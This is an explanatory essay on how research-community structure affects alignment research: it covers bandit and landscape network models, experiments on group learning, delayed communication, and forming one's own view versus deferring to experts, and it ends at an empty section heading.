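# Engineered independence in alignment research: the practices and what network models say about them

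## What engineered independence is and how the network model works

Engineered independence is any deliberate arrangement that makes researchers' starting points, evidence or choices less dependent on one another's. AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than the people who supervise them. The field uses several of these arrangements to avoid settling too early on a wrong approach.

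Alignment researchers mostly work within research agendas, which are connected programmes of work built on one view of what the alignment problem is and how to solve it. For example, proponents of scalable oversight expect people to supervise very capable systems with the help of other AI systems, and they study how to keep that supervision accurate. An older survey, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, listed many agendas and remarked that the big laboratories "seem to be betting the farm on scalable oversight". According to the survey, the bet depends on capabilities not jumping suddenly and on being able to correct any wrong lessons that systems carry from training into new situations.

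Early agreement does little harm in a field where a decisive experiment can overturn it, but alignment has no such experiment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that researchers cannot directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI is aligned. They measure proxies, such as a model's score on an honesty evaluation, and judge how much the proxy tells them about the system they care about. Two research agendas can therefore both produce encouraging results for years while one is wrong. If all the people and money move to the wrong one, nobody produces the results that would expose the mistake, and a developer may trust a dangerous system because of it.

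### Four practices, and four things "independence" can mean

Some senior researchers advise newcomers to form their own view first, by working out what the problem is and what might solve it before reading the established answers. This gives the newcomer an inside view, which is a model of the question built from reasons they can state and defend. It can differ from their all-things-considered view, which also gives weight to what others think. A second practice is to fund people outside the main groups, so that somebody works on agendas that no institution has taken up. In adversarial review, an organiser asks critics to find where an agenda fails. In delayed disclosure, researchers hold a result back for a time or show it to a few people first.

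People defend all of these in the name of independence, but the word covers four different changes. The first is different starting points, where researchers begin with different beliefs about what will work, however much they talk afterwards. The second is fewer channels, where each researcher hears from only a few others. The third is later contact, where everyone eventually hears from everyone, but only after a period of working apart. The fourth is assigned directions, where somebody decides who pursues what, so a researcher may spend her time on an approach she thinks is second best.

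Two people can share many assumptions without ever speaking, for example because they had the same teacher, and they can disagree about most things even if they share an office.

Forming one's own view first changes the starting point by postponing contact with the consensus, but it doesn't permanently close any channel. Delayed disclosure postpones contact for a whole field, and it means fewer channels if the result is never released. Adversarial review assigns a direction, because the critic's job is to look for flaws whether or not she believes in the agenda. It also opens a channel, since author and critic have to answer each other. Funding outsiders is the hardest to classify because its effects depend on the terms of the grant, so two programmes with the same slogan can do quite different things. A funder who picks applicants for their unusual ideas adds different starting points. If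 the applicants then work far from the main groups, they also have fewer channels. If the grant ties them to a topic, the funder has also assigned a direction.

### The two-option bandit model

Much of the formal case for independence comes from network epistemology, which studies how a group's pattern of communication affects what its members come to believe. One of its main tools is the bandit problem, a repeated choice between options whose success rates are unknown, where the only way to get evidence about an option is to try it. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler who wants to know which of two machines pays better has to play both. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Zollman used a model of this kind, developed by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, to represent a community of scientists.

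*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains the model using doctors who choose between two drugs. Every doctor knows drug X, which works half the time. A company brings out drug Y, which in the simplest version of the model has a success rate of either 0.5 + g or 0.5 − g. The doctors know these two possibilities but not which is true. Each doctor starts with a prior, a random number between 0 and 1 that represents how probable she thinks it is that Y is the better drug. She prescribes Y if this probability is above 0.5 and X if it is below. In each round she treats a fixed number of patients with the drug she prefers and counts the successes. Before the next round, she uses her own count and those of her neighbours, the doctors she is linked to, to update her probability by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light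 of evidence.

The revision is easy to do by hand. If a doctor sees s successes and f failures of drug Y, she multiplies the odds she gave to Y by

((0.5 + g) / (0.5 − g))^(s − f)

so only the surplus of successes over failures counts. Take g = 0.1, which makes the factor 1.5 for each surplus success. A doctor who puts the probability at 0.4 prescribes X and would learn nothing about Y by herself. If one neighbour reports six successes in ten with Y, the surplus is two, the odds rise from 2:3 by a factor of 2.25 to 3:2, and her probability is now 0.6. In the next round she prescribes Y.

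The links make up the network. In a complete network, everyone hears from everyone. In a sparse network, each member hears from only a few others, as when the doctors form a ring and each hears only from the two beside her. Each doctor sees her neighbours' results but not their beliefs, and she infers nothing from a neighbour's choice of drug in itself. She always picks whichever drug looks better to her at the moment and never tries the other out of curiosity.

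That last rule allows lock-in, a state in which nobody tries the better option any more, so no new evidence can correct the error. Zollman illustrates it with four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment is superior at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The treatment is superior, but only the last two researchers try it, and by bad luck both get results that count slightly against it (each result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse). All four hear both results, and their probabilities fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46, so nobody tries the treatment again. The probability of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most confident researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have fallen to about 0.56, and she would have tried the treatment again.

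Zollman explicitly states two conditions that the trap requires. First, the evidence researchers get must depend on what they choose to test, because if evidence about the new treatment reached them anyway, they would discover their mistake. Second, work on the old treatment must teach them nothing about the new one. The trap therefore works in only one direction, since a group that wrongly favours the new treatment keeps testing it and discovers the mistake.

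Alignment research seems to meet the first condition fairly well, since researchers mostly learn whether an agenda can succeed by working on it. It is less clear that the field meets the second, because researchers may well learn something about one agenda from a test of honesty built for a rival. To the extent that they do, the field could recover from a mistake more easily than Zollman's four researchers can.

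The model also assumes that everyone has the same goal and disagrees only about how to reach it. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that "alignment" covers several competing technical ideals. It accepts evidence that the field has relatively insular research communities, but holds that this evidence cannot settle whether the ideals behind their work conflict. When two agendas aim at different ideals, neither corresponds to the better drug in the model, and a field that keeps both going is not doing so to find out which is better.

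A group with a common aim avoids lock-in through transient diversity, a period in which its members pursue several options before converging on one. Each kind of independence can prolong that period by changing a different part of the model. Different starting points widen the spread of priors, fewer channels remove links, and later contact delays links until after some rounds. Assigned directions suspend the rule that each member does what looks best to her. Most of the simulations behind the case for independence in science varied the links. In some of them, sparse networks reached the truth more often than complete ones, though more slowly. Rosenstock and colleagues call this the Zollman effect and find it only where the two options are hard to tell apart.

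### Rugged landscapes

In bandit problems, everybody knows a short list of options from the start. A second family of models, which Zollman (2025) describes in *Beliefs and Social Networks* as landscape search, drops this assumption. In these models, hundreds or thousands of possible solutions are arranged in a space, each with its own payoff, and searchers move through the space to find a good one. If the payoffs rise smoothly to a single peak, anyone who keeps taking steps that improve their payoff will reach it. A rugged landscape has many local peaks, so improving step by step can end at a mediocre solution.

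A small example shows how copying can leave researchers stuck with a worse solution. Nine solutions lie in a row, with payoffs of 2, 4, 6, 5, 3, 4, 7, 9 and 8. One researcher is at the third solution, which has a payoff of 6, and she stays there because both neighbouring solutions have lower payoffs. A second researcher is at the sixth, which has a payoff of 4. If she can see the first researcher's result, she copies that solution, and both stay at a payoff of 6 for good. If she cannot see it, she moves to the solution with a payoff of 7 and then to the one with 9. Once she reports this, the first researcher can adopt that solution too.

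The colleague's report of 6 was accurate, but it did damage because it was the best result anyone had so far. In a bandit problem, the group has tried the better option and abandoned it, whereas in the landscape model nobody has tried it yet. Which model suits alignment better depends on the decision. The bandit model is closer for a funder dividing money among existing agendas, while the landscape model is closer if the worry is that nobody has thought of the right agenda yet. Where people start matters more in the landscape model, because it determines which hill they climb.

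Zollman reports the same broad finding for both families. Diversity in what people try helps a group when the problem is hard but does little when it is easy, because most individuals would solve an easy problem alone. Diversity also makes the group slower to agree.

### One round with numbers

A single round shows why isolation might help and what its drawback is. Suppose the old method succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 60%, but four researchers do not know the new method's rate. Each starts with a flat prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and runs 10 trials of the new method. After s successes in n trials, a researcher expects a success rate of (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is below one half exactly when fewer than half of the trials succeed. She therefore keeps the new method if at least half of her trials succeed and drops it otherwise.

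If the four pool their results, they all judge by the same 40 trials, of which 24 succeed on average. The binomial probability of 19 or fewer successes is 7.4%, and in that case all four leave together and lock-in follows immediately.

Now let each of them see only her own 10 trials. Four successes or fewer come up with a probability of 16.6%, so a researcher on her own is more than twice as likely to give up the better method. For all four to give it up, four separate samples have to mislead, and the probability of that is 0.166 to the fourth power. This comes to 0.08%, or about once in 1,300 attempts. (Counting a tie against the new method raises the three figures to 13%, 37% and 1.8%, and leaves their order as it was.)

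Isolation protects the group, then, while it makes its members err more. In the pooled group an average of 0.3 researchers out of four end the round with the wrong belief, and in the isolated group 0.66. In just over half of all cases at least one of the isolated researchers has abandoned the better method. Anyone advising a single researcher who wants to be right should tell her to read everything her colleagues have found. Anyone advising the group might say the opposite. Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011), in *The Independence Thesis*, defend the general claim: rational individuals can form an irrational group and the other way round, so that rules of method for communities and rules for individuals are logically independent. (Their "independence" is a relation between two sets of rules, and has nothing to do with how much researchers talk.)

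Isolation has a second drawback when the new method is worse. If the method succeeds only 40% of the time, the pooled group is still using it after one round in 13% of cases, while at least one isolated researcher is still using it in 84%. She will eventually find out that it is worse because she keeps testing it, but her effort until then is wasted.

Isolation helps only if the researchers pool their results later, and the benefit depends on when they do. If the four share their results straight after the first round, they see the same 40 trials as before and drop the better method with the same probability, 7.4%. Suppose they instead stay apart for a second round, in which only those who still believe in the new method run 10 more trials, and then all four share everything. The probability that they drop it together is then 4.5%, compared with 8.5% by that point for a group that pooled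 from the beginning. The gain comes entirely from the extra trials that researchers ran because they had not seen the others' bad results.

But if they never pool their results, anyone who gave up on the new method after the first round stays wrong permanently, because she learns nothing about it by using the old one. And researchers who have split one large question into parts must combine their findings at some point to answer it, as Angere and Olsson (2016) point out.

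The two remaining kinds of independence leave all communication channels open. In the first, one member of the pooled group starts out as confident in the new method as if she had already seen it succeed in 8 out of 10 trials. She gives up only if 16 or fewer of the 40 pooled trials succeed, which cuts the chance that all four abandon the method from 7.4% to 0.8%. In the second, everyone keeps their original starting beliefs, but one researcher is assigned to run 10 more trials of the new method whatever the first 40 show. In the 7.4% of cases where all four would have abandoned the method, a little over two times in five her extra trials bring the overall success rate back to at least half, and the others return to the method. That leaves a 4.2% chance that the group is still wrong.

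In this small example, one stubborn optimist helps the group more than a full round of silence does, and nobody has to ignore any data. The ranking doesn't tell us much, though, because it depends on the optimist happening to favour the good method. If she favoured a bad one, she would be slow to abandon it. The assigned researcher doesn't depend on that luck, but somebody has to choose and fund the assignment.

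All of these figures also depend on each researcher's bad luck being independent of the others'. If the four isolated researchers unknowingly worked from the same 10 results, they would all drop the better method in 16.6% of cases, which is worse than pooling. Alignment researchers have reason to worry about this because they rely on proxies. If every team uses the same flawed honesty evaluation, they will all err in the same direction whether or not they talk to each other. Closing communication channels or delaying contact does not address this kind of error. Addressing it requires researchers who measure something else, and some are more likely to do so if they start from a different view of the problem or are instructed to look elsewhere.

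## The proposal that scientists should communicate less

Cutting communication between teams might still help keep one team's error from spreading to the others, and Zollman based practical advice on that possibility. He wrote in 2007 that if accuracy matters above all else, "we should prefer communities made up of more isolated individuals" (quoted by Rosenstock and colleagues). He limited the claim to some circumstances and acknowledged that isolation makes communities slower.

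This case separates one kind of independence from the rest, because the simulated communities differ only in the number of communication channels between researchers. In every community, researchers start with random beliefs, nobody assigns them a direction, and they exchange results from the first round.

### The simulations

Bala and Goyal, whose model Zollman adapted, proved that an infinitely long line of people who each see only the neighbours to their left and right is certain to settle on the better option, under mild assumptions about their starting beliefs. This is no longer certain if everyone can also see a small group, which Zollman calls a "royal family", because a run of bad results in that group reaches everybody at once.

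Real communities are finite, so Zollman simulated small ones arranged as a complete network, a ring (which he calls a cycle), or a wheel, which is a ring where one researcher also exchanges results with everyone else. The new method was always slightly better, with a success rate of 0.501 against 0.5 for the old one. Each researcher ran 1,000 trials per round. A run ended when everyone had gone back to the old method or when everyone was more than 99.99% sure that the new one was better. Zollman ran each arrangement 10,000 times.

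At every network size he tried, researchers in the cycle found the better method most often, followed by those in the wheel and then those in the complete network. In a rerun of the simulation with ten researchers, the cycle succeeded 97% of the time and the complete network 89%. But successful complete networks needed far fewer rounds than successful cycles, with the wheel again in between.

To test whether the wheel's middle place was due to its central figure, whom everyone watches, Zollman simulated every possible network of three to six researchers. Among the six-person networks, the best predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and sparser networks succeeded more often. Clustering, the degree to which a researcher's contacts are also in contact with one another, also reduced success. Inequality in the number of contacts did not predict success. In four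 of the five most reliable networks, removing any one link would have split the network in two, whereas the fastest networks were complete or at most three links short. All the six-person networks succeeded in 80% to 90% of runs, but their average times ranged from a few hundred rounds to more than 1,200, so a community could spend much longer to gain a few percentage points of reliability.

Zollman traced the difference to inertia. He compared 100 runs of the complete six-person network with the most reliable six-person network. After the new method gave poor results, about four times as many researchers changed their minds in the complete network. When only one researcher was still using the new method, she was almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round if she was in the complete network, although only one new set of results had come in for either network. She was closer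 to indifference in the complete network because of what she had heard from the others in earlier rounds.

### Peptic ulcers

In a second paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman repeated the result with a richer representation of belief and added a historical case. Early in the twentieth century, researchers disagreed about whether stomach acid or bacteria caused peptic ulcers. In 1954 a study by Palmer convinced them that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and the field accepted acid as the cause. The study was flawed, but the consensus held until Warren and Marshall published their work on stomach bacteria in 1983. If fewer researchers had known of Palmer's study, some might have kept looking for bacteria and found them sooner.

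The case fits lock-in well. A single report reached nearly everyone, work on the rival theory largely stopped, and evidence that could have corrected the mistake did not appear for almost thirty years. It fits the model's mechanism less well, because misleading results in the simulations come from bad luck, and anyone who repeats the trials often enough will find the truth. Palmer's result came from a flaw in the study. A researcher who had never heard of it could have made the same mistake by using the same methods, so the field needed someone to look for the bacteria differently.

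It is also a case in which the abandoned theory turned out to be right. Fields also drop wrong theories because of one influential study, but those cases save effort and historians rarely study them. We therefore cannot infer from one memorable failure how often fast communication does harm.

### How hard the problem has to be

Zollman's two methods differ in success rate by only 0.001. If the better method succeeds 50.1% of the time, a researcher would need about a million trials for its lead over 50% to reach two standard errors. A batch of 1,000 trials produces fewer than 500 successes, and so counts against the better method, 46% of the time.

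Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model to test the effect of making the problem easier. They compared the cycle with the complete network, varying the better method's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7 and the community size from 4 to 100 researchers, and simulated each setting at least 10,000 times. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials per round, the cycle's advantage shrank quickly as the gap between the two methods' success rates grew. The middle column below, which follows from the binomial distribution, shows why.

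| Success rate of the better method | Chance that 1,000 trials count against it | Lead of the cycle over the complete network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.501 | 46% | about 8 percentage points |
| 0.51 | 25% | less than 2 points |
| 0.525 | 5% | none |

Suppose that five of the ten researchers try the new, better method in the first round and share the results of their 5,000 trials. If the method's success rate is 0.501, the pooled results count against it in 44% of cases. If the rate is 0.525, this happens in about one in 5,000 cases, so isolating the researchers would prevent very few mistakes.

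The cycle's lead also depends on the batch size, the number of trials per round. Rosenstock and colleagues fixed the better method's success rate at 0.51, varied the batch size from 10 to 10,000, and found that the lead was larger for small batches. A community needs about the same total amount of data whatever the batch size, but with small batches its members reconsider more often, so they have more chances to give up on the better method after a short unlucky streak.

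Limiting communication has less benefit in a larger field, because a complete network with more researchers collects more evidence in each round and is less likely to reach the wrong conclusion through bad luck. With 100 researchers and the tiny gap Zollman used, the complete network succeeded in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in all of them, a difference of about nine communities in a thousand. The complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle took 1,977. If a round lasted a month, that would be 20 months compared with 165 years. The cycle would also run almost 200 million trials, compared with 2 million for the complete network.

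These times probably overstate the delay somewhat, because a run lasts until the last researcher is convinced, and most researchers in a ring may have adopted the better method long before then. But no plausible correction would make a hundredfold delay worth a gain of less than one percentage point.

Zollman wrote that the order of the three networks stays the same whatever the gap. Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the order reverse either, but they object that over most of the range they explored, the difference between the networks was too small to detect, while the delay remained.

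The ranking of the networks does reverse in a related model by Kummerfeld and Zollman (2016), in which researchers explore, or try the option they think worse, with some fixed probability. When Rosenstock and colleagues reran this model with eight researchers, those in the cycle earned more on average than those in the complete network if they all explored 5% of the time, but less if they all explored 35% of the time. Here too, the gap between the networks narrowed as the better option became easier to recognise. So if researchers already explore enough on their own, closing channels removes useful information without adding diversity the group needs.

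### Withholding data where data are scarce

Cutting communication helps only in small communities that collect small samples and compare theories of similar quality. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that the advice to communicate less therefore amounts to withholding data from researchers exactly where good data are hard to get.

This objection doesn't refute the model, in which the benefit of extra trials of the new method outweighs the harm of isolation. It matters because a community can get the same extra evidence without hiding anything. Researchers who are more stubborn or more willing to explore would keep testing both theories. A field could also require a set amount of data before it accepts or rejects a theory. Either way, researchers could use everything their colleagues have found.

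*Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) compares several such substitutes. The paper varies the density of the network, the size of the community, the strength of prior beliefs, the method by which researchers learn, and the presence of weak ties (occasional links between otherwise separate groups). Reducing connectivity was only one of several ways to avoid settling too early on a bad theory. Gains in accuracy often required a lot of resources, which is a concern for the substitutes as well as for isolation. A field that keeps more people on a doubtful theory has to pay them, whether they stay because they are stubborn or because they have not heard the evidence against it.

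Nobody knows which real communities resemble which settings of the model, so Rosenstock and colleagues conclude only that confidence in the effect should fall. But some transient diversity was needed in all the models they discuss.

### What happens when people search

On a rugged landscape, a network with fewer channels delays the spread of good solutions but does not block it, as long as people keep copying. A person who copies a good solution shows it to her own neighbours, who can then copy it. In the bandit model, by contrast, researchers do not pass on what they hear, so a result from the far side of the ring can reach someone only indirectly, by changing what her neighbours decide to test.

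Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated this kind of search. Their searchers improve their solutions in small steps and copy any neighbour who has a better one. Groups in less connected networks took longer but ended with better solutions. The simulation predicts that long-run performance rises steadily with the average number of links between two members, so the networks that spread news most slowly eventually do best.

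In *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, Mason and Watts (2012) tested the idea on groups of 16 people and found the opposite. The groups did better in networks with shorter paths, where news needs fewer steps to reach everyone. Zollman, in his 2025 overview, lists the experiment among those showing that limited information can improve a group's performance. Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, instead list it as support for efficient networks, meaning those with short paths. Their classification is better because the groups with shorter paths came out ahead.

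Brackbill and Centola attribute the conflict to earlier experiments that had relaxed parts of Lazer and Friedman's model. For example, participants saw signals that did not clearly separate a solution's quality from its popularity. Brackbill and Centola therefore built an experiment that followed the model closely. They recruited 180 people with training in statistics and ran eight trials, each with two groups working on the same problem. Seven trials had groups of 10 and one had groups of 20. One group was fully connected, and the other was a ring in which each member saw the solutions of the four people nearest to them. Members of the fully connected group saw only the four best solutions on a leaderboard, so that both groups had the same amount to read.

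Participants chose which variables to include in a statistical model. In one trial, they predicted a large company's weekly sales from 14 possible variables, which allow 16,384 combinations. In each of 15 rounds, a participant could add or remove one variable, or copy a solution she could see. If a change made her result worse, the software notified her and restored her previous solution. She could earn up to $10, depending on how accurate her predictions were.

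After the first round, the average solution in the complete groups was 69% better than in the rings, because 64% of the complete groups' members had immediately copied the best solution they could see. By the end, the ring had beaten the complete group in all eight trials, on both its best solution and its average. (With eight pairs, this result gives a p-value of 0.008, the lowest the test can produce.) The rings' best solutions were 20% better on average. Four of the eight rings found the best possible solution, and none of the complete groups did.

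The share of exploring moves was practically the same in both kinds of group, but the groups differed in where people explored from. Most people in the complete groups had moved to the same place and searched around it, while people in the rings were spread over more of the landscape and tried 36% more distinct solutions.

This is good evidence that the mechanism in Lazer and Friedman's simulation works in people when they follow its rules, but two features of the experiment limit how far it applies to a research field. First, the software enforced the rule against accepting a worse result, even temporarily. A researcher who is free to accept worse results for a while has another way to leave a local peak, although Brackbill and Centola report simulations in which random moves to worse solutions left the pattern intact. Second, the ring was much better connected than "sparse" suggests. In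 a ring of ten people who each see four others, any two members are at most three steps apart, so news could cross the whole group in three of the 15 rounds. The experiment is therefore evidence for a short delay, but not for keeping anyone uninformed for long.

*Social Learning Strategies Modify the Effect of Network Structure on Group Performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) helps to explain why experiments on the same question disagree. According to *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), it found that a network's effect depends on how its members copy each other. If everyone adopts the best solution they can see, good solutions already spread quickly, and a sparse network protects diversity. If people instead follow the majority, new solutions catch on slowly, and a dense network makes up for the delay. Groups do worst when the network and the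 copying rule both favour quick agreement, or when both hold it back. Brackbill and Centola's participants saw a leaderboard and earned money for accuracy, which pushes people towards copying the best.

Other studies also support partial connection. Hemmatian and colleagues report that Derex and Boyd (2016) found that partially connected groups beat fully connected ones at innovations that combine separately developed lines of work. A fully connected group may never develop a second line, because everyone joins the first one that succeeds. Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) found that dense networks did best on smooth landscapes and sparser ones did best on harder problems. Rosenstock and colleagues found something similar for bandits. Almaatouq and colleagues (2020) found that networks that start sparse and grow denser can beat any fixed arrangement, which favours adding contact later over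 permanently having fewer channels.

*To connect or not to connect (and if so, to whom)?* (2025) reports an experiment with a looser task, such as inventing a marketing slogan. Teams whose members were linked in a ring, with four contacts each, tended to produce more varied and better ideas than fully connected teams, but people in the fully connected teams were more confident and more satisfied. There were only four sessions per condition, so the result needs repeating. If it holds, researchers cannot judge from their own confidence or satisfaction whether people in their field communicate too much.

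### Why Wu and O'Connor advise against it

Wu and O'Connor (2023) reviewed the mechanisms that modellers had proposed for preserving diversity and asked which are worth using. They advise against limiting communication in general, because they expect the harm to outweigh the benefit. Zollman cites them for the danger that some ways of preserving diversity leave a community polarised.

One objection is that limiting communication would be hard to carry out, because scientists want to share their work and have many places to do it. Somebody would have to hold fewer conferences, slow the journals down or cut money for travel, and it is unclear who would agree to that. Even if it worked, the benefit would depend on how hard the problem is, which those in charge would usually not know in advance. On an easy problem, they would slow everyone down for almost nothing. If they cut communication too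 much, the community might never reunite, and some groups would go on working with the worse theory. Limiting communication would also weaken the norm that academic scientists share their findings, which has value far beyond any one dispute.

Wu and O'Connor make an exception for temporary isolation that serves as a check. The Event Horizon Telescope project, which produced images of a black hole, had four imaging teams that worked separately. Each developed its own method, tried it on test data and made an image from the real data before the teams met to compare. Because the images were similar, the teams could be more confident that none had simply adopted another's mistake. Wu and O'Connor point out that this differs from what the bandit models recommend. Isolation kept the four teams' methods different while they worked on the same question, whereas in Zollman's model it keeps people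 working on different theories.

For alignment, the telescope's example may be more useful. If the main danger is that several teams trust the same flawed evaluation, it would make sense for them to build their evaluations separately and compare the results on a fixed date. Until then, they would avoid discussing the evaluations but could still communicate about everything else.

Wu and O'Connor's case is strongest against a general policy of reducing communication. Experiments with people support brief and partial separation somewhat more than the bandit models do, at least for open-ended search. But a funder who accepts this still has to know that the problem is hard and that people are copying the best solution they can see. Brackbill and Centola suggest that organisations could first reward people for holding diverse and even inferior solutions, and they recommend fewer meetings and smaller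 groups where organisations can't do that.

### What travels along a channel

The models so far concern how many links there should be between researchers. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) examines what researchers share through those links. Its simulated researchers can hold two rival theories at once. Each researcher estimates what she would observe if each theory were true, and separately assigns weights to the theories according to how much she favours one over the other. She can share her estimates, her weights or both. The paper's example is the eighteenth-century dispute about combustion, in which one theory held that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston and the other that they take up oxygen.

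In one simulation, 24 researchers in a complete network first saw materials lose mass when they burned, which favours the phlogiston theory. After 80 rounds the evidence changed and the materials gained mass. Four researchers saw the change clearly, but for the other twenty, the new evidence on gas and mass counted for only a hundredth of its usual weight. When the researchers shared how much they favoured each theory, the twenty became almost certain of the oxygen theory. When they kept this private, the twenty did not become almost certain within the 600 rounds. Sharing estimates alone made their predictions slightly better but moved them towards the oxygen theory even more slowly than no communication at all.

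Hallgren and colleagues also compared four networks in which researchers used both kinds of sharing. The change of theory spread fastest in the complete network and in a wheel whose hub was one of the four well-informed researchers. It spread more slowly between loosely linked communities, and it was still spreading in the ring when the simulation ended. A sparsely connected field may therefore be slow to abandon an accepted theory after a few of its members have found that it is wrong.

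The comparison cannot show whether sparse networks protect a good theory from premature rejection. The simulated researchers do not choose their experiments, and both theories stay available throughout, so the researchers cannot stop producing the evidence that would revive the losing theory. This prevents lock-in, so a dense network carries little risk in the simulation. Hallgren and colleagues say that they did not test the benefit of keeping a currently disfavoured theory.

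Their distinction still suggests a milder intervention than cutting links. In this model, people changed theory mainly because they were told which theory others favoured. If the same holds in a real field, researchers who fear premature agreement could publish all their data but wait longer to announce which agenda they think will win. But well-founded verdicts would also spread more slowly. In the simulation the well-informed minority was right, but a mistaken preference would spread just as readily under the averaging rule.

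How scientists communicate with each other can also affect the public. *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake*, by Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers, models a public that learns from a scientific network. When nobody in the model was biased, a highly connected scientific network made the public less likely to favour the correct theory. If this result carries over to alignment research, early agreement among researchers could also mislead the officials and developers who rely on them.

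### The conditions, and whether alignment meets them

The following conditions come from the models and experiments above. No one has measured any of them for alignment research, so the judgements are rough.

- The options must be hard to tell apart with the available data. Alignment plausibly meets this condition, since its researchers rely on proxies. However, the model is about two options of nearly equal quality. If one agenda would work and another would fail completely, the gap is large, and the difficulty lies in the measurements.

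- The community must be small. In the simulations the cycle had a clear lead with ten researchers and almost none with a hundred. The whole field is larger than that, but the people who know one agenda well enough to test it may number only ten or twenty. The condition may hold within an agenda's immediate circle and fail for the field.

- Researchers must change course on small batches of evidence. This seems likely wherever a few striking results can redirect people's work. A field that waited for replications before moving would be much less exposed.

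- Someone who leaves an option must stop learning about it. Alignment probably meets this only in part, since evidence can carry over from rival agendas.

- People must rarely test what they believe to be the worse option. Alignment probably fails this condition to some degree. Many agendas exist side by side, and some funders deliberately support unpopular ones. The more exploration of this kind there is, the closer the field comes to the settings in which the complete network does better.

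- Misleading results must come from independent bad luck. This is doubtful for a field whose teams share evaluations, models and methods.

- On a rugged landscape, people must copy the best solution they can see. Some alignment researchers surely move to whatever agenda has the most impressive recent results. Others follow the majority or their employer, and for them Barkoczi and Galesic's finding points towards more communication.

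- Somebody must be able to close the channels. A laboratory can decide what its own staff publish, but nobody controls what researchers post online or discuss with friends at other organisations. A funder could keep a few groups apart for a few months at most.

- There must be time to wait. Alignment is badly placed here, because its results are of most use before developers deploy the systems in question. A delay of a few weeks, on the scale of the three rounds in Brackbill and Centola's rings, might be affordable. A delay on the scale of the large simulated cycles would mean that the answer came after the decision.

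## Forming one's own view before reading the consensus

A newcomer can work out her own view before she adopts anyone else's, without any colleague having to withhold results. This takes a few weeks or months of one person's training, so it is much less disruptive than cutting communication across a field. The practice is meant to give researchers different starting points, since people who reason their way to a position separately should disagree in more ways than people who take their positions from the same few senior researchers.

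### What the advice recommends

The guide *How and why should I form my own views about AI safety?* calls forming an inside view "the standard advice" for aspiring AI safety researchers, and also for policymakers and grantmakers. It argues that people's opinions remain largely unfounded if they have no model of how AI might cause a disaster and what success would look like. People who act on such opinions may put great effort into work that doesn't matter, or even do harm. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a series of interviews with alignment experts, asked participants to answer from their own model of the world as far as possible and to avoid deferring to others.

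Researchers who teach the method usually advise a newcomer to begin by asking people who work on different agendas how exactly their research would reduce the risk. She repeats each answer in her own words until the other person accepts her summary, and only then considers whether she agrees. To build her own view, she splits a broad claim, for example that work on AI risk is valuable, into narrower ones: that very capable AI will arrive within some decades, that it would be dangerous by default, and that people can do something about it now. She keeps splitting these until she reaches points where she has to take somebody's word. She looks for counter-arguments along the way and tries some research early, before her view is complete.

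This order puts other people's views before the newcomer's own judgement, so it doesn't quite match the slogan of thinking before reading. The mathematician Richard Hamming recommended the stricter version in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*. He told researchers to make sure they understand the problem and then to "refuse to look at any answers" until they have worked out how they would solve it themselves. Hamming's version delays contact with the consensus, whereas in the version common in alignment the newcomer hears everyone's reasons from the start. She stays independent by not counting the fact that somebody believes a claim as evidence for it.

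The EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, calls this second kind of independent belief an "independent impression", meaning one that someone forms without deferring to the beliefs of others (*Independent impression*). In *Independent impressions*, Aird (2021) recommends keeping track of this impression separately from one's all-things-considered view. Aird says people should feel free to report their impression even when experts disagree, and should make clear which of the two they are reporting, but should base decisions on the all-things-considered view.

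### The case for deference

*In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that people should give their own judgement no more weight than anyone else's of equal quality. In Lewis's example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other all their reasons. Adam still thinks there is an 80% chance that a certain tree is an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40%. An outsider who knew only this would say 60%, and over many such disputes the midpoint would have a smaller average error than either person's view. Lewis concludes that Adam and Beatrice should adopt 60% as well, because a person's judgement isn't more reliable just because it is their own.

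The benefit of averaging grows with the number of people. If their errors are independent, the average of ten estimates has about a third of the typical error of a single estimate, and the average of a hundred has a tenth. A newcomer who faces a group of experts is both outnumbered and less expert, so she should move nearly all the way to their view.

Some people who teach newcomers to form inside views concede much of this. They expect a majority vote among five respected alignment researchers to be right more often than most newcomers' own conclusions. They also warn that an inside view feels true to the person who holds it, although many people hold contradictory ones with equal conviction. The advice can also harm newcomers who think they must settle every question before starting work, because they may become anxious and get stuck. People in supporting roles can do useful work without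 a detailed view of their own.

Deference works less well where experts get little feedback. A mathematician may soon learn that a proof has a gap, whereas an alignment researcher can be wrong about an agenda for years without finding out. Lewis accepts that when the experts disagree, the modest conclusion is to have little confidence in any answer. A newcomer may be right to believe this, but it doesn't help her choose which agenda to work on.

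Lewis also points out a danger in his own proposal. Suppose Beatrice adopts 60% and announces it, while Adam still says 80%. A third person, Charlie, privately thinks 40%. If he averages all three figures, he gets 60%, but the three private judgements average only 53%. Charlie's result is higher because Beatrice's 60% already includes part of Adam's opinion, so Charlie counts that part twice. Lewis's solution is for people to report what they think "by my lights" and to keep the modest figure mainly for their own use. He and Aird therefore agree on what people should tell each other, although Lewis starts from the value of deference and Aird from the value of independent impressions.

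### How a cascade starts

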